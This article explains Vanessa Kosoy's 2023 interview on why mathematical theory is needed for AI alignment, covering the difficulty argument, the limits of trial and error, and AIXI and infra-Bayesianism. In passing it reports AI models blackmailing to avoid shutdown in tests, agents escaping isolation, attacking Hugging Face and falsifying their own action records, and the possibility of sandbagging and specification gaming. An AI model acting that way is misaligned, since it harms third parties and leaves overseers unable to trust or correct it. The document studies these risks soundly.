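# Vanessa Kosoy on why theoretical research matters for AI alignment: the 2023 interview with Will Petillo

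## What is the interview about, and why does Kosoy think alignment is hard?

Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician in Israel who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users value. Kosoy thinks that experiments on existing systems cannot by themselves make later, stronger ones safe, and that the missing part is a mathematical theory of agents. Will Petillo interviewed Kosoy about this on video in late 2023 for a series called "Guardians of Alignment" and posted the transcript on 4 December to LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI (GreaterWrong, 2023).

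Petillo aimed the conversation at relative beginners. It has no equations, and some of the answers leave out steps in the argument. Three pieces that Kosoy wrote the same year supply most of the missing steps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), from 19 April, is a long technical overview of Kosoy's research programme. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, from 27 December, discusses a dispute between two well-known alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, from 31 December, compares the routes by which the field might reach a solution. According to the podcast episode *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, Petillo is also the onboarding team lead at PauseAI, a grassroots movement that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. Still, a couple of the questions challenge Kosoy's argument where it most needs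 challenging.

### Kosoy's background

Kosoy came to alignment from industry. After a bachelor's degree in mathematics, Kosoy worked for many years in software, mostly on computer vision, as an algorithm engineer, team leader, R&D manager, consultant and startup founder. About ten years before the interview, Kosoy came across work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter that treated general AI as a mathematical object, which led to LessWrong and Yudkowsky's warnings about human extinction. In Petillo's transcript, Kosoy says the danger became convincing only in mathematical form, when Kosoy saw that nothing in the models requires an AI to care about people.

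Kosoy began the research as a spare-time project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew up around Yudkowsky and was more or less the first organisation to work on extinction risk from AI, later began to fund it, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund made it a full-time job. In an older profile, Kosoy describes being a MIRI research associate, funded but not employed by the institute. Kosoy did not make the same move when MIRI turned from mathematics to policy.

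Kosoy's current LessWrong profile lists three positions: research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory; director of AI research at ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, a research and advocacy organisation in Israel; and doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. Kosoy does the same research in all three. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy wrote that CORAL's team was two people, Kosoy and Alex Appel, and that it had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third person, but the request raised nothing. Other funders have given money, and ALTER (2026) reports support for Kosoy's work there until about the end of 2027.

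### Agents, goals and learning

By "agent" Kosoy means a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it, and uses those models to make long-term plans. Humans qualify, and so would aliens. The usual way to write down a goal is a utility function, $U$, which gives every possible course of events a number, higher for the ones the agent prefers. An ideal agent then follows whichever policy (a rule for what to do after any history of observations) has the highest expected utility:

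$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} \zeta(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

Here each $\mu$ is a hypothesis about the world that the agent considers, $\zeta(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives it, and the last term is the average utility that policy $\pi$ would earn if $\mu$ were true. In these terms, alignment means getting a system to maximise a $U$ that matches what people value.

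A utility function alone does not make something an agent. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely the one that rewards exactly that behaviour. In Kosoy's definition, what distinguishes an agent is mostly that it learns and plans. Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical account of what agents are and what they can do, and it aims to make this informal definition formal. Other people have tried this with tools from logic, while Kosoy's own programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, starts from the mathematics of learning.

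In the interview, Kosoy stops Petillo to distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Artificial intelligence is the attempt, since the 1950s, to build thinking systems without much idea of what thinking is. Machine learning is a more specific approach from roughly the 1980s, based on the idea that the core of thinking is learning, which means taking data from an unknown environment and building a model of it. Examples include fitting a curve to points and support vector machines, an older method whose mathematical theory Kosoy says is basically solved. Deep learning is a family of learning algorithms that use artificial neural networks, and it took off around 2010. Researchers worked out most of its details by trial and error, and nobody has a good theory of why it works.

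Kosoy accepts the bet on machine learning and thinks the success of deep learning strongly supports it. But the agenda is not specifically about deep learning, because some other algorithm might produce human-level AI. In any case, the theory has to cover humans too, because Kosoy wants to use it to design an AI that learns human values from humans.

### The argument that alignment is hard

In the interview the argument comes out over several answers. Put in order, it has five premises:

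1. Any goal can go with any level of intelligence.
2. Human values are a very small target in the space of possible goals.
3. Enough optimisation pressure leads to capable agents, and nothing comparable leads to agents with human values.
4. A harmless AI is not enough. People need an AI defence system, Kosoy's term for an aligned AI strong enough to protect them from unaligned ones.
5. An AI defence system would have to act far outside the human data it learned from, and nobody knows whether its alignment would survive there.

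Petillo recognised premise 1 as the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised, and Kosoy agreed. The thesis is almost trivial in the formula above, because no amount of improvement to the agent's beliefs $\zeta$ or its search for a good policy changes $U$. But this only shows that a highly intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible. Developers don't choose an AI's utility function at random, so the argument still needs a reason to expect bad goals in practice.

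The narrow target is part of that reason. People care about love, friendship, sex and their own idea of beauty, and Kosoy traces all of these to accidents of evolution on one planet. Most possible minds would share none of them. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy borrows Yudkowsky's analogy that a rocket whose designers overlook something important is much likelier to explode than to turn out unexpectedly fuel-efficient. Ignorance about AI should therefore make people more worried, even if they cannot say what will go wrong.

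This argument is weaker if training can reliably steer a system towards what its developers want, because the smallness of the target would then matter little. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference that bear on how hard such steering is. One proves that aligning a system to "all human values" is intractable even under best-case assumptions. The other proves that corrigibility, roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, belongs to a narrow set of objectives to which the main bound doesn't apply. So the target does look hard to hit, but corrigibility may be an easier one. Kosoy considers learning people's values more promising than corrigibility, and it isn't obvious that the bound rules this out, since Kosoy's proposal has the AI learn the values of its user and not everybody's at once.

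Premise 3 comes from Nate Soares's 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*. Optimisation pressure here means any process, such as training or natural selection, that keeps favouring whatever scores better. Soares argues that very different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same simple logical structure underlies them all. Capability therefore acts like a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But a system's capability doesn't determine its goal, and no equally strong well pulls that goal towards what humans want. Soares's main example is evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like food and sex, and who invented condoms once they were intelligent enough.

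Soares draws a stronger conclusion from this than Kosoy does. Soares imagines a company that easily trains its AI to obey instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly. Then the AI's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn", and the training to accept shutdown stops working while the abilities remain. Soares thinks this outcome is predictable. In the interview, Kosoy claims only that trial and error could very plausibly produce highly capable agents long before anyone understands enough to align them.

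The difference matters because the stronger claim is in dispute. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, lists among the replies Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and Beren Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). If Pope is right, Soares's argument loses its main example. Kosoy's argument is less affected, because it uses evolution at this point mainly to show that a crude search can stumble on intelligence, as evolution plainly did. Millidge's thesis is a bigger problem for Kosoy, because if alignment does generalize further than capabilities, premise 3 is false in either version.

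Petillo raised a different objection, that instrumental convergence might draw agents' goals together. This idea, which Bostrom also popularised, is that almost any sufficiently strong optimiser will want certain things, such as survival, because they help with nearly every other goal. Kosoy replied that goals do converge, but on the wrong things. Survival, resources and greater intelligence are useful to the AI, but securing them brings it no closer to caring about friendship. The shared goals may even make matters worse. According to Soares, they are why the shutdown training fails, since a system that wants almost anything has a motive to stay switched on.

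### Why a harmless AI is not enough

Kosoy argues in the interview that building only weak or passive systems would not solve the problem. An algorithm that does nothing is perfectly safe, but it would still be technically possible for somebody else to build a dangerous superintelligence. The solution has to include something that deals with that possibility, and Kosoy thinks this will have to be an AI with superhuman ability to model the world and plan in it.

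Yudkowsky's circle had long discussed a similar idea as a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger. The notorious example is melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI). In *Critical review*, Kosoy finds that phrase loaded with assumptions and likely to start unproductive political arguments. The term "AI defence system" leaves open what the system would do. A footnote in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, for instance, allows for a system that keeps people from creating unaligned AI instead of fighting rogue AIs.

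Premise 4 is most open to challenge on whether laws and treaties could do the preventing without advanced AI. Kosoy considers this option in the same essay, calling it the "Butlerian metastrategy", and rejects it for two reasons. Kosoy thinks an adequate defence without advanced AI is probably much harder to create than a technical solution to alignment, and success would mean giving up the enormous good that such AI could do. Kosoy doesn't argue for the claim about difficulty at any length, so a reader with more faith in regulation, or less in mathematics, could reasonably disagree. Kosoy does want restrictions, but as a way to gain time. Kosoy would prefer to halt other work on AI capabilities as far as possible, then develop the theory, test it at minimal risk, and finally deploy a defence system.

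Premise 4 also explains why the agenda is about agents, even though many useful AI systems are not agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents a dilemma about any aspect of intelligent agency that people do not understand. An AI that lacks this aspect is probably too weak to protect anybody. If the AI has it, the system contains something its designers cannot explain, and since the system has to hit a small target, they have probably missed.

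### The limits of imitating humans

Petillo also argued that it should help that modern AI learns from human-generated data and operates in human society. Kosoy agreed that it does, but questioned how much. The more complex a concept is, the more examples a learner needs to get it right, and human values are extremely complex. A language model that imitates people may behave well in the kinds of situations people write about, but an AI defence system would face situations, and make plans, that no human text describes.

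The December essay adds a reason to doubt that imitation can get that far in the first place. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text $x_t$ that really came next, given everything before it. Nothing in the sum marks some pieces as more important than others. If a user wants a correct answer, it makes no difference whether the answer has British or American spelling, but the loss penalises a wrong guess about spelling just as it penalises a wrong guess about the facts. If people often make a certain mistake, the loss rewards the model for making it too. So imitating a human expert well enough to solve a problem is harder than solving the problem, and *Critical review* concludes that an agent designed for the task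 would need far fewer resources.

Developers can get around this by first training a model to imitate humans and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. Kosoy noted that this was already standard practice in 2023. The resulting system can be much stronger, but it no longer simulates a human, so it loses the supposed safety of imitation, and developers again face the full problem of knowing what it is really pursuing.

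Kosoy said in the interview that language models were not doing anything "strongly superhuman", apart from the breadth of their knowledge. This was true of the models of 2023, but it is no longer true in mathematics.

Premises 1 to 4 do not depend on the remark, because they concern what agents could be like and what protection would require, not what models can do in a given year. Premise 5 partly depends on it. Imitation alone might well keep a system near the human level, but reinforcement learning need not, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. Planning in the open world has no such check, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that an AI defence system is within reach. The worry about alignment far from the training data remains, and it is more pressing now that systems in some fields do go far beyond that data. Kosoy's expectation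 in 2023 that dangerous AI was still decades away is weakened most. It is not one of the five premises, but it rested on a similar judgement about how much the existing systems lacked.

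## Why does Kosoy think experiments alone cannot make AI safe?

The obvious way to find out whether a system stays aligned outside its training data is to test it. AI companies already train a model, test it, correct whatever went wrong and repeat. Researchers call the hope that this will be enough "prosaic alignment". In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy describes an ideal exchange in which experimenters find new phenomena for theorists to explain, and theorists work out which experiments would be most interesting. But Kosoy thinks theory has fallen far behind in AI alignment, and that experiments without theory will fail when failure matters most.

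### Trends can break

Petillo suggested instead collecting data on the systems people actually use, looking for patterns, and revising those patterns when new data contradict them. Kosoy replied that nobody can reliably extrapolate such patterns without an underlying theory. A trend may hold for years and then fail when the system enters a different regime. Developers may also switch to a different algorithm, and the old measurements would then describe systems that nobody is building any more.

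Water is a simple example of the first problem. Somebody who cooled it from 90 °C to 10 °C would see it get steadily denser, and would have no reason to expect it to start expanding below about 4 °C or to burst pipes when it freezes. More measurements in that range wouldn't help, but understanding how water molecules fit together would. Deep learning also has odd transitions, such as "grokking", in which a neural network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly starts getting them right. In her December 2023 review of Christiano, Kosoy mentions grokking as something that alignment researchers' usual informal reasoning about generalisation doesn't explain.

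So why can't researchers work out in advance what a network will do? Part of the answer is in how networks learn. A network is a function with a huge number of adjustable weights, $w$. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss $L$, which measures the network's errors on the training data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, which Petillo compares to a ball rolling downhill. If the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the steps are small enough, there is a textbook guarantee about where the ball will be after $T$ steps:

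$$L(w_T) - L(w^*) \le \frac{\lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2}{2\eta T}$$

where $w^*$ is the best possible setting of the weights. Given a limit on how far away $w^*$ is, anybody can calculate before training how many steps are certain to be enough. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex. The landscape has many hollows, and the ball could get stuck in a bad one. In practice it usually ends up somewhere good, and researchers have only partial explanations of why.

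Networks do not always learn what they are able to represent, so a theorem that they do cannot be the missing explanation. Kosoy points to "no-go theorems" showing that, for some data, a setting of the weights would fit perfectly, but neither gradient descent nor any other practical algorithm will find it because the problem is computationally intractable. If networks still learn so much, real data must have some property that makes it learnable. Kosoy guesses that this property involves compositionality, the fact that people can often describe the world as made of parts and treat what happens at different scales of space and time separately. The property seems to be much the same for text, sound and images, so it should have a simple mathematical description. Nobody has found one, although results exist for some simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers.

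This matters for safety because people who don't know what a method depends on can't tell when it will stop working. Even the convex guarantee covers only errors on the training data, but alignment depends on how a system behaves in situations unlike its training.

Kosoy thinks AI researchers have an advantage over physicists because they study algorithms, which are mathematical objects, and so can make progress without waiting for data. Kosoy finds it plausible that mathematics, together with what scientists already know about the physical world, could answer all the questions. That seems too optimistic, because the success of deep learning depends on a property of real data that nobody can yet describe. Studying what trained networks have learned looks like one of the better ways to identify that property. Kosoy accepts that the theory needs some empirical input here.

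Another objection is that developers don't need to extrapolate very far. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that existing training methods don't require a drastic jump from low intelligence to high. Developers can keep training as the system gradually improves, so each model is only a little beyond the last one they tested. Kosoy replied to Petillo that this always means looking one step ahead, when the cliff may be three steps ahead. Correcting the trend line after each step only helps if there is time to act on the correction. Which of them is right depends on whether there is a cliff, and smooth progress so far is only weak evidence that there isn't.

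### How far does alignment training carry?

Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come fairly close to testing this argument. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models and checked how well each method carried over to other situations.

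They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI was also more likely to reason openly about its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

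Training data that looked much less like the test worked even better. In this data, a human user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI answers carefully. Three million tokens (pieces of text) of such advice did as much good as roughly 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about AIs acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

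These results are awkward for Kosoy's argument. Training on giving advice in a chat carried over to acting alone with software tools, even though the two tasks are quite different. The experimenters discovered this without a mathematical theory of agents, and it improved their models.

On the other hand, Kutasov and colleagues discovered it by trying a lot of datasets, and several of the results surprised them. As a partial explanation, they think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But they can't use this explanation to calculate how far the advice training will generalize, or whether it will work on a much more capable model. They describe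 more or less the problem Kosoy complains about when they write that they lack systematic evidence about scale, and that gaps in their understanding limit their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings.

A later document from the same company is less encouraging about the results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them down into components that people could interpret. It has turned towards work that might help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to anticipate how training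 will shape the alignment of future models.

Anthropic plainly wants the ability that Kosoy says is missing. The team's change of direction also suggests that taking networks apart won't soon produce a complete explanation of deep learning, but it isn't evidence that mathematicians starting from theory would find one faster.

### When trial and error stops working

Even if nobody can predict where alignment will fail, developers could wait for failures and fix them one at a time. Kosoy tells Petillo that this will probably work for the problems of current models, such as false answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). She expects companies to patch these well enough for the products to make money.

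Kosoy objects that patches treat problems superficially. Kosoy expects that developers will eventually either miss a problem until the result is catastrophic, or catch it in time but not know how to fix it. The second case isn't safe either, because sooner or later somebody will go ahead anyway. If the catastrophe is human extinction, there is no next attempt. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate illustrates the difficulty on a small scale. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on something close to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

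Christiano has the best reply. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that a failure would be irreversible. But he complains that Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that people can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano thinks is wrong. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. They can even study in advance how an AI might pretend to be aligned to deceive its developers. The criticism is aimed at Yudkowsky, but it applies just as well to Kosoy's remark that the trial is over once everyone is dead, because people can still learn from the trials before that one.

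This is clearly right as a point of logic. Engineers can't let a full-size bridge collapse as a test, but they can learn a lot by loading a small model until it breaks, because they know how forces change with size. Without that knowledge, they would learn little about the real bridge from a model that held. Kosoy makes the same point about AI in her December review, where she says that experiments can be valuable, but especially when researchers have a theory to help interpret and extrapolate from them.

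Kosoy agrees that people will learn some things from experiments, but worries that without a halt to AI development they won't learn enough in time. One reason is that an AI could behave well almost always but differently at a single critical moment, for example by persuading somebody to release it from confinement. Further training might correct this behaviour straight afterwards, but the AI would already have been released. Another reason is that developers may train an AI on a subject with plenty of data and then rely on it for a subject with little data. The AI could fail at the second subject on purpose although it could succeed, and the developers might mistake this for a real limitation.

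Christiano concedes much of this argument. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* says that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. It adds that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. If the problem turns out to be severe and to emerge quickly, Christiano would much rather start with an approach that looks like it could work on paper. The remaining disagreement between the two is mostly about how much people can learn from weaker systems, and how fast.

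Opinion inside the companies doesn't settle the question. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Lindsey's findings give a more specific reason to side with Kosoy. Trial and error requires developers to notice errors, and one way they do so is by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which might make up for the loss. If they don't, developers will learn less from each test just as mistakes become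 more serious.

### Would convincing evidence come too late?

Petillo pressed Kosoy on whether there would be smaller failures that hint at the large one. Kosoy knew of some candidates, such as a program that "won" at Tetris by pausing the game forever and another that drove its boat in endless circles instead of finishing the race. In each case, the score the program maximised wasn't quite what its designers wanted. But these were toy examples, and a sceptic could always point to some difference between a computer game and the real world. Really obvious evidence would be AIs breaking out of confinement, hacking computers, copying themselves to other machines or manipulating the people in charge of them. Kosoy called this a "canary" that people should expect to see only very close to the point where it is too late.

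Some of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

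Two of the four things on Kosoy's list, escape and hacking, had now occurred. The investigation's main findings don't include the other two, although agents that falsify their own records are fairly close to deceiving the people who read them. As in the boat race, the agents pursued a score at the expense of what their designers wanted, but this time they harmed a real company.

If Kosoy was right about the canary, the danger is now very close. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger thezvi wrote that events had matched the predictions of people worried about AI in more ways than even thezvi had considered. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments, and that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar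 incidents. Such a short timeline is hard to reconcile with Kosoy's estimate, in the same interview, that dangerous AI was still several decades away, so either the canary came early or the estimate was far too long.

But usable warnings may also come sooner than Kosoy expected. The agents were pursuing a test score, and they left more than 70,000 messages and files behind. By the end of August, both OpenAI and the outside investigators had published reports, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A serious failure that people survive, investigate and learn from is the kind of feedback Christiano predicted.

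So far the second reading fits better. Kosoy expected this evidence to come too late to be of much use, but it has been useful. There may still be little time left, because the investigation doesn't show how close breaking into one company is to doing irreversible harm.

This uncertainty supports a broader point in the interview, that evidence of this kind won't settle the argument by itself. A sceptic can say that the agents were only doing what their training had rewarded, while others can answer that a real takeover might well begin that way. Kosoy hopes that theory could help. If researchers proved that a certain kind of failure is common to most possible learning systems, and then saw it in real ones, it would be much harder to dismiss each case as a one-off that the next patch will fix. Kosoy adds that the theory might instead show that everything is fine.

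### Climate change without the physics

Petillo found it odd that there is so little evidence of AI risk, and brought up climate change. Much of the worst damage there also lies in the future, but people can point to smaller disasters and to graphs of carbon dioxide against temperature. Kosoy liked the comparison but said the big difference is that climate scientists understand the physics of why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If they had only the graphs, their situation would be more like the one in AI, and people could argue forever about whether something else was causing the warming and whether some unrelated measure might stop it.

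The comparison holds up well on the value of knowing a mechanism. John Tyndall measured how gases absorb heat in the laboratory around 1859, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, long before anyone could point to a clear warming trend. A standard approximation for the extra heating, in watts per square metre, is

$$\Delta F \approx 5.35 \, \ln\frac{C}{C_0}$$

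where $C_0$ is the old concentration of carbon dioxide and $C$ the new one. Doubling the concentration gives about 3.7. Scientists can use this for concentrations that nobody has yet measured in the modern atmosphere, because it rests on how the gas absorbs radiation and not on the temperature record. How many degrees of warming follow is less certain, as Kosoy acknowledges. The closest thing in AI is probably the scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. They are useful, but they are still trend lines, and they predict the loss, not whether the model will blackmail anyone.

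The comparison is weaker in some respects. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way every year, while developers keep changing how they build AI. A theory of today's networks could be out of date before anyone finished it, which is one reason Kosoy wants a theory of agents in general. Physicists also didn't have to define a contested idea like "aligned" before they could start. People still argue about the climate despite having a good theory of it.

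Tyndall and Arrhenius are a good model for what Kosoy would like to see, where measurements feed a theory that goes beyond them. In 2023 Kosoy saw very little of this in alignment. The main exception was singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn, whose researchers worked much more closely with experiments than Kosoy did. Kosoy planned to set up an experimental group eventually, but thought the field needed more theorists first, since experimenters can't work with a theory that hardly anyone is developing. *Teaching Claude Why* has since given theorists a well-defined problem, which is to explain why a small amount of advice about other people's dilemmas changes what a model does in its own.

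## What mathematics does Kosoy propose?

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and most of its foundational work is an attempt to fix AIXI's defects.

### AIXI and its gaps

AIXI combines a prior with a decision rule. The prior, which Ray Solomonoff invented, is a way to write Occam's razor as mathematics. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, and gives shorter programs more probability. Roughly,

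$$\zeta(\mu) \approx 2^{-\ell(\mu)}$$

where $\ell(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the world $\mu$. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the probability. AIXI then follows whichever policy has the highest expected reward under this prior.

Petillo asked whether AIXI would be safe if somebody could magically compute it. Kosoy answered that it is "very, very, very not safe". It is perfect only in the sense that it is arguably the most powerful agent possible, and people would still have to give it the right utility function.

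No algorithm can compute AIXI, because even a single hypothesis can require an impossible amount of computation. Some programs take astronomically long to run and others never stop, and there is no general method for telling which ones. Having many hypotheses doesn't by itself make learning infeasible. For example, a Markov decision process is a world with a fixed list of states where the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. There are exponentially many ways such a world could work, but efficient algorithms can still learn which one is real.

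Another gap is that AIXI does best on average over all the worlds in its prior, but people live in only one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for a "frequentist guarantee", meaning that whichever hypothesis is true, the agent's behaviour approaches the best behaviour for that hypothesis, preferably at a known rate. The rate matters for alignment because an AI that needs a million years of data to learn human values would be useless. Kosoy sees human evolution as a hint that such guarantees exist, since humans were selected for things like gathering berries and running away from lions, but they can also design rockets.

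AIXI also values only what it observes. A person can care about how many people have malaria, including people they will never hear about, but AIXI's reward depends only on its own inputs. AIXI also judges simplicity from its own viewpoint, by the length of the program needed to describe its observations, whereas physicists call a theory simple if its equations for particles or fields are simple. Writing physics as equations for the colours at each point of somebody's retina would be extremely complicated. Kosoy calls this problem "Cartesian privilege", and infra-Bayesian physicalism is largely an attempt to solve it.

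Finally, AIXI assumes that the true world is in its hypothesis class. This is false even for AIXI if the world contains another AIXI, since no program can compute AIXI. The assumption is much further from the truth for a real agent, which can only use hypotheses it has the resources to compute.

To deal with the computational problem, Kosoy hopes to find a "frugal universal prior". It would favour simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, and be rich enough to describe the real world. But a computer should also be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a reasonable time, and to learn efficiently which hypothesis is true. Existing priors meet only some of these requirements. Markov decision processes with few states are easy to learn, but a world of 20 objects with 10 possible conditions each has $10^{20}$ states. Kosoy therefore wants a language that describes worlds in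 terms of their parts, so that an algorithm can exploit the structure instead of going through the states one by one. Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind language models, already learn something like this prior, but without a theory of deep learning nobody can say what it is.

Even the right prior couldn't make every simple world quick to learn. Suppose all the reward in some world is behind a password of 40 binary digits. The description of this world is short, but the agent may need up to about a trillion attempts to find the password. A realistic guarantee has to allow for simple worlds that take this long to learn.

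### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Why not just use the best hypothesis available, even if it isn't quite true? Sometimes this works. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it should give the next head a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

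If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this settles at 1/2, which is wrong but not terrible. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each long run by assigning a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, and that side doesn't appear at all in the next run. This keeps happening however much data the learner gets.

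Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent assumes only that the truth is in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. The average number of leisure trips from one neighbourhood is steady, but residents switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. A hypothesis can specify the average total without specifying how many trips go to each place.

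If the agent has one credal set $\kappa$, it picks the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in \kappa} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

If it has several hypotheses $h$, each of them a credal set, it gives them ordinary probabilities $\zeta(h)$ and takes the worst case within each:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{h} \zeta(h) \min_{\mu \in h} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

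When every set contains just one distribution, the minimum has no effect and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. The worst-case rule predates infra-Bayesianism; the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences in 1989.

Updating on evidence is harder. If the agent only conditioned each distribution on what it saw, it might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, because the observation can change what the worst case is. In Kosoy and Appel's rule, the agent also records the reward it would have expected in the branches that didn't happen. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

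Gelb also describes a bet that shows what the sets are for. There are two questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one and offers a bet on it, which pays \$1.10 for a right answer and costs \$1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks that his answer doesn't affect the truth. Whatever single distribution Bob believes in, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so the bet always looks good. But Omega can predict what Bob will say, and asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he can expect

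$$\tfrac14 (1.10) - \tfrac34 (1) = -0.475$$

dollars per round. An infra-Bayesian agent's credal set includes all the ways in which Omega might choose the question. Every way of betting loses money for at least one of them, while refusing always gives zero, so the agent refuses.

### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

Against Omega, pessimism is sensible. It looks much worse in a world that isn't out to get anybody. Suppose that an agent can pull one of two arms on a slot machine. Arm B pays 1 with a probability of 0.5. Arm A pays 1 with some probability $p$, and the agent knows only that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.9. The worst case for A is 0.4, so the worst-case rule picks B. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over $p$ expects

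$$\frac{0.4 + 0.9}{2} = 0.65$$

from A, and picks A. If $p$ is really 0.9, the cautious agent gives up 0.4 on every pull.

Whether this complaint is fair depends on why the agent doesn't know $p$. If $p$ is fixed, the agent should have a separate hypothesis for each value of $p$ instead of a single credal set, and it should try A to find out which hypothesis is true, much as a Bayesian would. The single set is for cases where $p$ might change from one pull to the next, perhaps in response to what the agent does, so that past results from A guarantee nothing about the next one.

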